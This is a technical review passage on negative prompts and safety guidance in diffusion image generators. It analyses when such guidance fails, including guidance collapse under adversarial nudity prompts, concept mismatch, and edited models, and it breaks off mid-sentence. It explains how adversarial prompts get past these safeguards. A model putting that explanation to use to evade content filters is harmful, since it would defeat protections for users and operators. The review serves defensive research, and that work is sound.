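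To test their window on a larger scale, Ban and his co-authors generated images from 1,000 captions in each of six datasets, using five seeds per caption. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, listed the objects in each image. The researchers then regenerated the images with one of the listed objects as the negative prompt, applied either at all 30 steps or only in the window.

| Judge | Objects removed, all steps | Objects removed, steps 5–15 | Comparisons in which the window stayed closer to the original |
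|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.46% | 54.16% | 82.84% |
| Human evaluators | 80.35% | 65.11% | 88.45% |

The caption of the paper's table gives the two removal rates the other way round. But the paper also reports the window's success relative to the all-steps baseline as about 85 per cent according to GPT-4V, which is possible only if the window removed fewer objects. The window thus preserved the picture better but left more of the unwanted objects in it. Guo and Du call the later start effective, although it lowered the removal rate while better preserving the background.

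### Preventing a concept instead of removing an object

An operator who wants to keep nudity out of all images has no original to preserve, unlike someone removing one object from a picture, so a missed removal matters much more than a changed layout. By that standard, the all-steps prompt did better in the test above, although it still left more than a third of the objects in place by GPT-4V's count.

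Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, start from a similar delay and recommend the opposite remedy. They generate videos and use negative prompts that describe violations of physical laws, for example a cold glass surface covered in droplets from the first frame, with no visible condensation. They argue that ε_p and ε_n differ little at the start, when the input is almost pure noise. The ordinary prompt then sets the layout nearly unopposed, and the negative prompt can only correct it afterwards. Their method divides the difference by its own length, so that the push has the same strength from the first step:

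ε̂ = ε_p + λ · (ε_p − ε_n) / ‖ε_p − ε_n‖

It also denoises a second video under the negative prompt, so that ε_n no longer comes from a video that the ordinary prompt has already shaped. (In the full method, both predictions in the formula already include ordinary guidance.)

A small difference between noise predictions can still matter early in sampling, because the formula for the estimated clean image, x̂_0, multiplies it by √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t. That factor is about 10 when ᾱ_t = 0.01 and 0.75 when ᾱ_t = 0.64. The same difference therefore shifts the estimated image about 13 times as far at the noisier step, which may be why Ban and colleagues saw early negative prompts rearrange the background.

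The most direct evidence on timing for safety comes from Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*. Their method steers away from a set of unsafe reference images y_i instead of a text. At each guided step it takes the estimated clean image and changes it to

x̂_0 + λ · (2Z/σ²) · (x̂_0 − Σ w_i y_i)

The weights w_i are largest for the references closest to x̂_0, so the image moves away from those it most resembles. Z measures the average closeness to the references, σ sets how far each reference's influence reaches, and λ sets the strength of the push. An image unlike any of the references receives almost no push.

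Kim and colleagues support early guidance with a theorem from control theory. They assume a function h that is positive for safe images and negative for unsafe ones. Let τ run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, and let β(τ) be the strength of the push. If the rate L at which the model's own motion amplifies the safety margin is constant, the result is

h(τ_c) ≥ e^(Lτ_c) · h(0) + μ ∫₀^τ_c e^(L(τ_c − u)) β(u) du

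where τ_c is the end of the critical window and μ measures how well the push aligns with the direction of safety. The exponential inside the integral explains the advantage of acting early. With L = 5 and τ_c = 0.4, for instance, a push at the very start counts 7.4 times as much as one at the end of the window, because the model's later motion amplifies it.

The theorem requires the push to point towards safety near the boundary, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Nobody can write down h for nudity, so the theorem supports a schedule but cannot certify that an image is safe. It also does not explain why late guidance would do harm, since every further push adds to the bound.

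The case for stopping comes from their experiments. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, 515 reference images and three sets of adversarial prompts designed to elicit nude images. They added their method to SAFREE, an earlier safeguard that filters the prompt's embedding. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts whose images a nudity detector still flagged. With guidance during the first 40 per cent of sampling, the rate fell from 27.8 to 5.1 per cent on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, from 35.3 to 16.4 on UnlearnDiff, and from 60.1 to 42.3 on MMA-Diffusion.

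They then lengthened the window at constant strength, lengthened it while keeping the total amount of guidance constant, and moved a short window to later steps. In all three comparisons, the attack success rate was lowest when guidance covered the first 20 or 40 per cent of the run, and it rose with longer or later windows. In some sample images, nudity that a short window had removed came back when guidance continued for longer. Kim and colleagues attribute this to prolonged guidance destabilising the denoising, which can leave images in the unsafe region. This suggests that the alignment they assume in their theorem no longer holds late in the run. However, they used λ = 0.03 in the constant-strength comparison, 20 times the value in their main experiment, and weaker guidance might do less damage over a long window.

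Stopping early also protects image quality, though it sometimes makes suppression slightly weaker. Another experiment used the method to keep an overfitted model from copying its training images. Applying guidance almost to the end of sampling reduced a measure of similarity to those images from 0.437 to 0.317, while applying it over only the first fifth reduced it to 0.338. But the longer window gave worse image quality, with an FID of 43.07 against 32.44 for the shorter one.

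### Whether the two results conflict

The recommended windows overlap when placed on the same scale, assuming that equal shares of a run correspond to similar noise levels.

| | Ban and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the push | Text | Reference images |
| Aim | Remove an object and keep the rest | Prevent nudity |
| Recommended window | Steps 5–15 of 30 | First 20 or 40 per cent of 50 steps |
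| Equivalent in a 30-step run | Steps 5–15 | Steps 1–6 or 1–12 |

Both papers find that guidance has to act before the middle of the run. They differ over the first four of 30 steps, and much of that difference comes from their aims. Ban and colleagues skip those steps to protect the layout, but a safeguard doesn't need to preserve it. The timing also depends on the source of the guidance, because a text prompt relies on attention finding the right region, whereas the reference images supply a direction as soon as the sampler has an estimate of the clean picture.

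These results leave open the risk that early guidance introduces nudity into a harmless picture. Kim and colleagues switch guidance on early and then off, the same order as in reverse activation. They counted nudity only for prompts designed to produce it and measured FID and CLIP score for ordinary captions, so their tests would not reveal the problem. Their guidance does at least fade when an image resembles none of the references. A plain negative prompt does not fade this way, and Ban's examples applied one for only three steps.

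The evidence therefore favours applying a text prompt used as a safeguard from the first step until at least the point where the layout has settled, around the middle of the run. This is an inference, because neither paper compared different windows for a text prompt against nudity. Instead of a fixed window, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) uses the current state of the image at each step to determine how strongly to intervene and when to stop.

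Fixed windows also suit only samplers with many steps, since a fifth of a four-step run is less than one step. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) weights a correction based on a safety detector by t/(1 − t), where t falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. The weight is 3 at t = 0.75, 1 at t = 0.5 and 1/3 at t = 0.25, so the correction is strongest early and fades without a cut-off.

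## When the prompt and the negative prompt lead to the same prediction

Under the plain rule, a negative prompt acts only through the difference between two noise predictions, ε_p for the user's prompt and ε_n for the negative prompt. If the two predictions agree, the negative prompt has no effect, whenever it is applied. *TraSCE* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, gives the example of an operator who sets "French Horn" as the negative prompt and a user who enters the same words as the prompt. The difference is then zero, so the plain rule steers towards a French horn. The 2026 revision calls this failure guidance collapse, states it as a proposition and measures how close adversarial prompts come to it.

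### Why a small gap lets the concept through

The proposition concerns the alignment gap δ, the length of the difference between the two predictions:

δ = ‖ε_p − ε_n‖

To prove it, take the plain rule, ε̂ = ε_n + s(ε_p − ε_n), subtract ε_n from both sides, and take lengths:

ε̂ − ε_n = s(ε_p − ε_n)

‖ε̂ − ε_n‖ = sδ

The guided prediction is therefore at a distance of sδ from the negative prompt's prediction. At s = 7.5, a gap of δ = 2 gives a distance of 15, and a gap of δ = 0.1 gives 0.75. When the gap is zero, the guided prediction equals the negative prompt's prediction (ε̂ = ε_n) at any guidance scale.

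δ measures the difference between the two predictions, so it can be small even when the prompt and the negative prompt are worded very differently. An adversarial prompt can therefore reduce δ without naming the concept. The noisy image also matters because both predictions start from the same x_t. Once x_t clearly shows an object, both predictions have to account for it, and the text has less influence on either.

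The collapse is harmful because ε_n is the prediction the network would make if someone had typed the negative prompt as an ordinary prompt. If the two predictions stayed identical for a whole run, the sampler would generate an image from the operator's list of forbidden terms at a guidance scale of 1. Guidance would not exaggerate the concept as it ordinarily does at 7.5, but nothing would oppose the concept either.

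An operator could easily catch a user who types the negative prompt word for word. Near matches are harder to catch. Jain and colleagues also examined the prompt "photo of a guitar" with the negative prompt "guitar". In an example with invented numbers, let the first component stand for the photographic look and the second for the guitar, with ε_∅ = (0, 0), ε_n = (0, 1) and ε_p = (0.1, 0.95). The gap is √(0.1² + 0.05²), or about 0.11. At s = 7.5 the plain rule gives

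(0, 1) + 7.5 × (0.1, −0.05) = (0.75, 0.625)

so the sampler still moves towards a guitar, at more than half the strength of the negative prompt's own prediction. The unconditional-anchored rule adds the same difference to (0, 0) and gets (0.75, −0.375), which points away from the guitar.

Jain and colleagues plotted the squared distance between ε̂ and ε_n during a run of the real model with these two prompts. The anchored rule tended to stay farther from ε_n than the plain rule, particularly in the later steps. The algebra predicts this wherever the gap δ is small, because the plain rule's distance shrinks to zero with δ, while the anchored rule's distance shrinks only to the length of ε_n − ε_∅. But this is a single pair of prompts, and distance from ε_n is an imperfect sign of safety. The plain rule moves a distance sδ from ε_n in the direction of ε_p, even if that direction adds more of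 the unwanted content. If the prompt's prediction were (0, 1.5), the plain rule would give (0, 4.75), which is far from ε_n and contains much more guitar.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about ordinary prompts in *Differential Vector Erasure*, where they propose a different method of removing concepts and explain why they consider negative prompts unsuitable. When the prompt is fairly short and names the same concept as the negative prompt, they write, the two predictions become similar and the prompt largely cancels the negative prompt's effect. They support this with the formula for the plain rule, not a measurement. The condition that the prompt be short makes sense, because a longer prompt usually describes other things too, and these keep the two predictions different, though the concept may still appear in the picture.

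### A toy calculation

A toy calculation can separate the concept from the rest of the prompt. Let d stand for the concept direction, ε_n − ε_∅, and define

a = (ε_p − ε_∅) · d / ‖d‖²

where the dot between the brackets and d is an inner product. The number a says how much of the concept direction the prompt's prediction carries. It is 0 if the prompt is unrelated to the concept and 1 if it expresses the concept exactly as strongly as the negative prompt does. Whatever else the prompt asks for is perpendicular to d and drops out of the calculation.

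Suppose the guidance scale is s and the prompt's prediction contains a times the concept direction. The coefficient of that direction after guidance is sa under ordinary guidance, sa − (s − 1) under the plain rule, and s(a − 1) under the anchored rule. At s = 7.5, the plain rule gives 7.5a − 6.5 and the anchored rule gives 7.5(a − 1). Sampling moves away from the concept when the coefficient is negative and toward it when the coefficient is positive.

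| Share of the concept in the prompt, a | Ordinary guidance | Plain rule | Unconditional-anchored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.867 | 6.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 11.25 | 4.75 | 3.75 |

Above a = 0.867, the plain rule steers sampling towards the concept it was meant to avoid. The anchored rule steers away from the concept until a = 1, where its total is zero and it adds no push. Above a = 1, both rules fail because the prompt expresses the concept more strongly than the negative prompt does. This could happen if a user describes something at length and the operator's negative prompt names it in one weak word.

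Even where a rule fails, the negative prompt removes part of the concept. At a = 1.5, the plain rule leaves 4.75, less than half of what ordinary guidance would produce. A total of zero does not guarantee an image without the concept, either. The sampler then follows the unconditional prediction for that concept, and a model trained on nude images will sometimes produce one unprompted.

Raising the guidance scale s, the remedy the table suggests, doesn't solve the problem. The plain rule's total equals 1 + s(a − 1), so a higher scale strengthens the push only when a is below 1. Going from s = 7.5 to s = 20 moves the turning point, a = 1 − 1/s, from 0.867 to 0.95. At a = 1, the total is 1 for every s. Above a = 1, a higher scale makes the problem worse. With a = 1.5, the same increase in s raises the total from 4.75 to 11.

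The calculation treats a as fixed, but in a real run it changes with the noisy image. The negative prompt may even increase a, since Ban and colleagues found that early negative prompting moves the prompted prediction towards the unwanted object.

The share a and the gap δ measure different things. If r is the length of everything in ε_p − ε_∅ that is perpendicular to the concept direction, then

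δ² = r² + (a − 1)²‖d‖²

The gap is zero only if the prompt contains nothing besides the concept (r = 0) and a = 1. Guidance collapse is therefore a special case of the failures in the table. In a prompt for a street musician with a guitar, suppose the street and the musician contribute r = 1, the guitar contributes a = 1, and the concept direction d has length 1. The gap then has length 1, the same as d, and the plain rule still leaves a total of 1 pointing towards the guitar.

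A small enough gap guarantees failure under the plain rule. Since (a − 1)²‖d‖² cannot exceed δ², the total 1 + s(a − 1) is at least 1 − sδ/‖d‖, which is positive whenever δ < ‖d‖/s. At s = 7.5, the plain rule always points towards the concept once the gap falls below about 13 per cent of the length of the concept direction.

### Prompts that name the object outright

If naming the forbidden object in the prompt always led to collapse, the plain rule should fail badly on such prompts. Jain and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten ImageNet object classes. Each prompt was "Image of a" plus the object's name, and the negative prompt described the same object. A standard image classifier then judged whether the object appeared.

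| Object | Recognised without a negative prompt | Recognised under the plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| English springer (a dog) | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 16.6% |
| Church | 73.8% | 21.2% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 26.8% |
| Gas pump | 75.4% | 40.8% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 45.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 19.4% |

On average, the plain rule removed about three quarters of the recognisable objects. It removed every recognisable French horn, the object that the first version of the paper used to illustrate collapse. Golf balls still appeared in nearly half the images, and gas pumps in more than half of those that would otherwise have contained one.

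These results are consistent with the proposition, which applies only once the gap has closed, but they show that naming the object often doesn't close it. The words "Image of a" separate the two texts slightly, and the rule multiplies any difference between the predictions by 7.5. In the toy calculation's terms, a was probably below 0.867 for French horns at the steps that decide the picture, and above it for many golf balls. Nobody measured a for these prompts, so this is only a plausible reading. The classifier also makes mistakes. Jain and colleagues warn, for instance, that it tends to detect a parachute in aerial views that may not contain one.

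The table shows that, with short and explicit prompts, the plain rule failed for some objects and succeeded completely for others. This is a reason to doubt the stronger version of the argument in *Differential Vector Erasure*, that a negative prompt struggles to remove anything the prompt names explicitly.

### How often adversarial prompts close the gap

To connect the proposition with actual attacks, Jain and colleagues compared the alignment gap during sampling for benign prompts and for adversarial prompts from the 16-token version of the Ring-A-Bell nudity set. The gap fell below 1.0 with probability 0.39 for adversarial prompts and 0.10 for benign ones. It was also more likely to fall below every other threshold they tried when the prompts were adversarial. They conclude that such prompts fall in the regime where the plain rule degenerates.

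If δ is the ordinary length of the difference, as in the proposition, a gap of 1.0 is small compared with the length of the noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on latents of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so a draw of standard Gaussian noise has a length of about 128. A gap of 1.0 is less than 1 per cent of that, and multiplying it by 7.5 brings it to about 6 per cent.

The fixed threshold of 1.0 is harder to interpret by other standards. Whether the plain rule must fail depends on how δ compares with the length of the concept direction, which the threshold does not account for. The same gap also shifts the estimated image most early in a run, so a gap just under 1.0 near the start can still correspond to two quite different pictures.

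A gap below 1.0 is also a poor alarm, even though it is about four times as likely at a step with an adversarial prompt (0.39) as at a step with a benign one (0.10). Suppose that one prompt in a hundred on some service is adversarial and that these measured probabilities hold there. Adversarial prompts would produce small gaps at 0.01 × 0.39 = 0.0039 of all steps, and benign prompts at 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099, so only about 4 per cent of the small gaps would come from attacks. An operator could use a small gap to trigger a gentle correction, but an operator who blocked every prompt that produced one would mostly be refusing harmless requests.

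### Predictions that converge for every prompt

A small gap between the two predictions might reflect the stage of sampling more than the prompt. As the noise disappears, any text has little influence on the nearly finished image, so all predictions could become similar.

Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2025) argue in *How Much To Guide* that guidance matters less late in a run because a less noisy image leaves fewer possible directions for denoising, so different predictions lead to similar results. They compared the prompted and unconditional predictions for 20 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-Σ, another image generator. The two predictions were nearly parallel at almost every step. An earlier study had reported that the similarity rose steadily towards the end of the run in its own models, but many of the models in this comparison did not show that pattern.

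Their results on image quality fit the idea that late differences matter less. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they switched guidance off after the first half of the steps and used only the prompted prediction for the rest. FID hardly changed, from 52.97 to 53.06, and the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 25.52 to 25.05. With guidance in only the first 30 per cent of the steps, the CLIP score fell further, to 24.32. The predictions are nearly parallel early on as well, yet early guidance clearly affects the image. A difference that is small compared with the predictions can still steer the sampler, because it recurs step after step and guidance multiplies it each time.

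In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images and used a much larger model as a stand-in for perfect predictions. This let them compare the small model's error with the difference between its predictions made with and without a class label. They measured noise by σ, its size relative to the unscaled image, which equals √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t. Above σ ≈ 5, where ᾱ_t is about 0.04 or less, the squared difference was fifteen times the error and consisted almost entirely of information from the label. Below σ ≈ 3, where ᾱ_t is above about 0.1, the squared difference was smaller than the error, and the share of it that depended on the random seed used in training grew from 17 to 42 per cent.

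These results concern the distance from a prompted prediction to the unconditional one, but they also limit the alignment gap. The gap cannot be longer than the two routes through ε_∅ put together:

δ ≤ ‖ε_p − ε_∅‖ + ‖ε_n − ε_∅‖

If both prompted predictions lie close to the unconditional one, they also lie close to each other, even when one prompt is for a nude and the other for a teapot. At such steps, a small gap is weak evidence that the two prompts mean the same thing, and part of the gap may be random error. The gap may still be useful for guidance. In experiments by Backour and colleagues, applying guidance only below σ ≈ 3 improved FID by 4 to 10 per cent, while applying it at high noise made FID worse.

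Similarly, *Differential Vector Erasure* found that on FLUX, a newer model, the velocities predicted for an unwanted concept and for a harmless substitute differ very little near the end of sampling. The paper uses this to explain why Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), an earlier safeguard, works poorly on such models. SLD corrects only the parts of the latent where the prompt's prediction is close to the unwanted concept's. If predictions for different prompts are close across the whole latent near the end of sampling, closeness no longer shows which parts need correcting.

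The benign prompts in Jain and colleagues' measurement are a control for this kind of convergence. If falling noise brings all predictions together, it does so for benign prompts too, and their gap was below 1.0 at only 10 per cent of steps. If the two groups covered the same noise levels, general convergence therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 39 percentage points measured for adversarial prompts. The other 29 must come from something specific to the adversarial prompts or the images they produced.

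The mechanism in the proposition may not be the explanation, because the gap between the two predictions could also shrink as a result of a successful attack. Once the layout has settled and the noisy image contains a nude figure, both predictions have to account for that figure. A single probability for all steps cannot distinguish this from a gap that was small at the start and let the figure form. Plotting the gap by step, for attacks that succeeded and attacks that did not, would help to tell the two cases apart.

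The choice of benign prompts also matters. Since δ² includes r², a prompt rich in unrelated detail has a wide gap for that reason alone. Jain and colleagues observe that many adversarial prompts are not meaningful text, so these prompts may contain less unrelated detail. If the benign prompts were ordinary captions full of people, places and objects, part of the contrast could reflect those details rather than the concept. Equally incoherent prompts of the same length, but without sexual content, would be a better control.

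A relative measure avoids some of these difficulties. Choi and colleagues compare the prompt's distance from the unconditional prediction with its distance from the negative prompt's prediction:

‖ε_p − ε_∅‖² − ‖ε_p − ε_n‖²

In the notation of the toy calculation, this measure equals (2a − 1)‖d‖². The unrelated content r appears in both terms and cancels. The measure is positive when ε_p is closer to ε_n than to ε_∅, that is, when a > 0.5. When all predictions converge, ‖d‖ shrinks too and the measure goes to zero, whereas the alignment gap alone would suggest a collapse. Dividing the measure by ‖d‖² would determine a, but the quotient would be unreliable at steps where ‖d‖ is mostly model error.

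### Failures without a small gap

In the same measurement, the gap was at or above 1.0 with probability 0.61, so most adversarial steps fell outside the small-gap range. The threshold is arbitrary, so some of those steps may still have been close enough to collapse to cause trouble, and a collapse confined to a few early steps could determine the layout. But a run in which the push works at most steps has many chances to recover, so collapse alone is unlikely to explain every failure of the plain rule.

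Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial prompts still get through when the rule starts from ε_∅ instead of ε_n, because the remaining difference ε_p − ε_n is large enough to steer the image. In the toy calculation, these are the cases with a above 1, where the difference points towards the concept.

Their test of a higher guidance scale supports this reading. When they raised s from 7.5 to 20 under the plain rule, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell's 38-token prompts rose from 28.42 to 49.47 per cent. It also rose on the other two sets, and FID on ordinary captions worsened from 18.33 to 25.33. If the gap had been exactly zero at every step, the guided prediction would have equalled ε_n at both scales and the rate would not have changed. If a had been below 1 for most prompts, the rate should have fallen. The formula 1 + s(a − 1) predicts a rise when a is above 1. The evidence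 isn't conclusive, since a scale of 20 also distorts images, which can affect what a nudity detector flags.

The anchored rule gives a rough estimate of how many failures are due to collapse. It removes the fallback to ε_n but leaves the difference ε_p − ε_n unchanged, and on the 16-token prompts it eliminated about two thirds of the successful attacks. Collapse probably caused no more than that share, because the anchored rule also pushes slightly harder against the concept at every step. At least a third of the successes on this set therefore seem to come from prompts whose predictions differ from the negative prompt's and still lead to nudity.

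## When the words of the negative prompt do not capture the concept

A prompt can produce a forbidden image even when its noise prediction stays far from the negative prompt's. One cause is a mismatch between the concept the operator wants to exclude and what the model learned in training to associate with the words of the negative prompt. The sampler steers away from ε_n, the noise prediction for those words, and never receives the concept itself. If c is the concept and w is the words, negative prompting works against p(w|x), the model's estimate of how well the words fit the image x, and against p(c|x) only as far as the two agree.

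In an invented example, the first component of each prediction stands for blood and the second for weapons. The unconditional prediction is (0, 0), the negative prompt "blood" gives ε_n = (1, 0.1), and a prompt for an armed fight gives ε_p = (0.2, 0.8). At s = 7.5 the plain rule yields

7.5 × (0.2, 0.8) − 6.5 × (1, 0.1) = (−5, 5.35)

The sampler moves away from blood, but it is still pushed towards weapons with nearly the full strength of 6 that ordinary guidance would give. Guidance has not collapsed, because the gap between the two predictions is about as long as the concept direction. Starting from the unconditional prediction changes little, because the anchored rule gives (−6, 5.25). Adding "weapon" to the negative prompt would help. If the new prediction were (0.7, 0.7), the result would be (−3.05, 1.45), which pushes less strongly away from blood and only slightly towards weapons.

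### Nudity and violence

Jain and colleagues tested the plain rule on a narrow visual concept, nudity, and a broad one, violence. Their negative prompt for nudity listed eight terms for states of undress and body parts. It lowered the attack success rate on the 77-token Ring-A-Bell prompts from 85.26 to 17.89 per cent. Their negative prompt for violence was "violence, blood". On a Ring-A-Bell set aimed at violent images, it lowered the share of flagged images only from 99.6 to 94.8 per cent.

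Part of this contrast comes from the detectors. NudeNet, the nudity detector, looks for exposed body parts, which are roughly what the negative prompt lists. The violence test used Q16, a classifier that judges whether an image is inappropriate. Other researchers also use Q16 to detect harassment, hate and self-harm, so the attack could still count as a success even if the negative prompt removed all the blood from an image. Jain and colleagues call violence loosely defined and its detection noisy, and they treat their violence figures as indicative only.

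The breadth of the concept probably matters too. Suppose that violence takes several forms c_i, such as a stabbing, a bombing or a beating, and that each image shows at most one. The direction that raises the probability of violence fastest is then

∇ log p(c|x) = Σ_i [p(c_i|x) / p(c|x)] · ∇ log p(c_i|x)

so the right direction depends on which form is taking shape in the noisy image. A perfect network would do this weighting by itself when given the word "violence". A real one learned from captions, and captions more often name the soldier and the rifle than the category they belong to. The link between the abstract word and any one of its forms may therefore be weak.

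Concrete words might then work better, and results from Choi and colleagues seem to support this. With "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded" as the negative prompt for violence, the share of flagged images on three Ring-A-Bell sets fell from 99.2 to 76.0 per cent, from 96.4 to 62.8 per cent, and from 97.2 to 74.4 per cent. Both teams generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and flagged them with Q16.

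However, the two results cannot be used to compare the word lists directly, because the prompt sets and the rules differ. Choi and colleagues' baseline uses the sign-flipped rule, whose weight on the concept direction does not depend on the guidance scale. A stronger push away from the concept could explain the larger drop even if the wording made no difference. Easier prompts are a less likely explanation, since 50 per cent of attacks succeeded against Jain and colleagues' method in their own test and 54 to 68 per cent did in Choi and colleagues' test. A direct comparison would run both lists on the same prompts with the same rule and weight.

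Choi and colleagues list their method's dependence on user-chosen words as one of its limitations. They add that their measure of how strongly a user-specified concept is present does not establish whether an image is harmful.

### What the model treats as a prompt's opposite

Even a concrete word with an obvious meaning can fail as a negative prompt. In *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) paired the prompt "an airplane standing on the runway" with negative prompts such as "flying", which improved the picture for some random seeds but not others. The prompt "a cat and a dog" has no natural opposite, and trial and error led to the negative prompts "brown" and "ugly".

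One proposed explanation for such failures is a semantic gap, in which the model's concepts only roughly match human ones. Under the anchored rule, the sampler favours images with high odds p(y|x)/p(n|x), where y is the wanted prompt and n the negative one. If the model assigns both texts similar probabilities for an image, the odds stay near 1 and the negative prompt contributes little, even if the two texts look like opposites to a person.

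Their remedy is to find out what the model itself treats as the opposite. They look for the negative prompt that makes the odds change most steeply with the image, which amounts to making ‖ε_p − ε_n‖ as large as possible. With the length of ε_n held equal to that of ε_p, the farthest vector is −ε_p. Sampling with that prediction alone would aim at a density proportional to 1/p(x|y), which in general is not a proper probability distribution and would not keep the sampler near realistic images. Desai and Vasconcelos therefore aim at p(x) · [p(x)/p(x|y)]^s, and the noise prediction becomes

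ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_∅ − ε_p)

This is the sign-flipped rule with the user's own prompt as the unwanted concept. A user can apply it in any interface that has a negative prompt by leaving the main prompt box empty and typing their prompt into the negative one.

The procedure, diffusion-negative prompting, has three steps:

1. Generate an image with the formula above.
2. Describe that image in words, either by hand or with a captioning model.
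3. Generate the final picture with the original prompt and the description as its negative prompt.

In one example, Stable Diffusion drew distorted hands when prompted for a woman in a black dress on a red carpet with a ring on her finger. The opposite image showed a house. Using its caption, "a white home with a garage and grass in the front yard", as a negative prompt improved the hands, though few people would have thought to try it. A prediction carries information about colour, layout and lighting as well as subject, so its arithmetic opposite can differ from the prompt in many ways unrelated to logical negation.

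Desai and Vasconcelos checked that such captions work as the procedure implies. They ran the model with an empty prompt and only the caption as negative prompt, and the pictures matched the original prompt, which the model had not received. In a human evaluation of prompts with two objects, raters chose the new image as more correct in 64 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary Stable Diffusion image in 19 per cent. For prompts about hands, they chose the new image in 60 per cent and the ordinary one in 20 per cent. Captions written by a model worked almost as well as those written by people. The paper also reports better results than with random negative prompts or a standard list of them, so the gain does not come merely from using any negative prompt.

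These experiments concern image quality and fidelity to the prompt, not safety. Diffusion-negative prompting starts from a known prompt and finds text that strengthens it, but an operator needs the reverse, text that represents an unwanted concept whatever the user types. The method still suggests a way to check a proposed negative prompt, which is to enter it as an ordinary prompt and see whether the images cover everything the policy is meant to exclude.

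### Models already edited to forget the concept

Editing a model's weights can separate words from a concept on purpose. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, asked whether negative prompts still help after such editing. They describe ESD, one of the fine-tuning methods, as reducing the difference between the prediction for the concept and the unconditional prediction. If it succeeds completely, ε_n equals ε_∅ and the concept direction has zero length. The sign-flipped rule then subtracts nothing, and the plain rule becomes

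ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅)

which is ordinary guidance. A user whose prompt reaches the concept by other words meets no opposition from the negative prompt. Fine-tuning might also overshoot and put ε_n on the far side of ε_∅. Subtracting the concept direction would then push towards the concept, and the negative prompt would make matters worse.

Shin and colleagues ran their tests on DUO, a method that fine-tunes the model on pairs of unsafe and safe images. A parameter β controls how close the edited model stays to the original, and lower values change the model more and make it safer. Shin and colleagues combined four edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with SLD and SAFREE, which both rely on lists of words. They measured the defence success rate, the share of images that the detector classifies as safe. The nudity test used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts and a list of seventeen terms. The violence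 test used 150 prompts from I2P, a benchmark introduced with SLD, and the list "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, and horror".

The results with SLD, in per cent, include a version in which a computed embedding replaces the words:

| β | Nudity, edited model alone | Nudity, SLD with words | Nudity, SLD with embedding | Violence, edited model alone | Violence, SLD with words | Violence, SLD with embedding |
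|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 98.9 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| 2,000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For nudity, the words added at most about five percentage points to defence success. With SAFREE they sometimes lowered it, for example from 92.6 to 84.2 per cent at β = 500. For violence, the paper's title overstates the result. The words raised defence success from 18.7 to 58.0 per cent on the least edited model, and they stopped helping only as the editing became stronger. This pattern fits the explanation that editing shrinks the concept direction, but Shin and colleagues did not measure the direction's length. They also did not test ESD or plain negative prompting, so the algebra above is a prediction for those cases.

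The embedding comes from concept inversion, which other researchers had developed to show that edited models still contain the erased concept. Shin and colleagues use it for defence. They take images that show the concept, keep the network's weights fixed, and adjust a text embedding until the network predicts the noise in those images as well as possible:

c* = argmin_c E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

This is the ordinary training objective, except that only the embedding is updated. The resulting vector need not correspond to any word. Using it as the negative condition restored much of the lost protection. On the least edited model, defence against nudity with SLD rose from 48.4 to 93.7 per cent. The network still had a direction for nudity, but the seventeen terms no longer captured it.

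The repair needs harmful images (77 for nudity and 150 for violence in these experiments) and about 15 minutes of computation for each edited model. An embedding may be reusable across models, since one from the β = 500 model gave 90.5 per cent on the β = 2,000 model with SLD.

The embedding also moved images further from those of the original model. For nudity at β = 2,000, the similarity score (maximum 1) was 0.78 with words and 0.71 with the embedding. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the original model often generates the image that the safeguard has to prevent when given an adversarial prompt. The score does not distinguish the removal of nudity from damage to the rest of the picture.

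### When wanted and unwanted content overlap

A direction can represent the unwanted concept well and still carry something the user wants, so subtracting it removes both. *Decoupled Safety Control* calls this entanglement. One of its sample prompts asks for an underwear advertisement with an athletic model, where the permitted body and the forbidden nudity have much in common.

Jain and colleagues measured a possible case of such overlap in artistic styles. With "Van Gogh" as the negative prompt and the plain rule, the share of images that GPT-4o recognised as his style fell from 100 to 47 per cent. Recognition of Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio also fell, from 94.9 to 82.7 per cent. Choi and colleagues tested their own rule and found a similar drop with GPT-4o, from 90 to 74 per cent. But their thirty human judges identified the other painters slightly more often with the negative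 prompt (81.6 per cent) than without it (80.3 per cent). Errors by GPT-4o may therefore explain part of the apparent damage.

*Decoupled Safety Control* attributes the problem to using a single unsafe condition, such as a list of words, for many purposes. Most safeguards use that condition to define what to avoid, detect whether it is present, and determine both the correction and how long it lasts. This works when the harmful content is explicit, but when harmful and harmless content overlap, the condition cannot also indicate what to preserve, so the correction is either too weak or too broad.

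The proposed method, DSC, is an addition to an existing safeguard and leaves the list of words unchanged. At each sampling step it goes through five stages:

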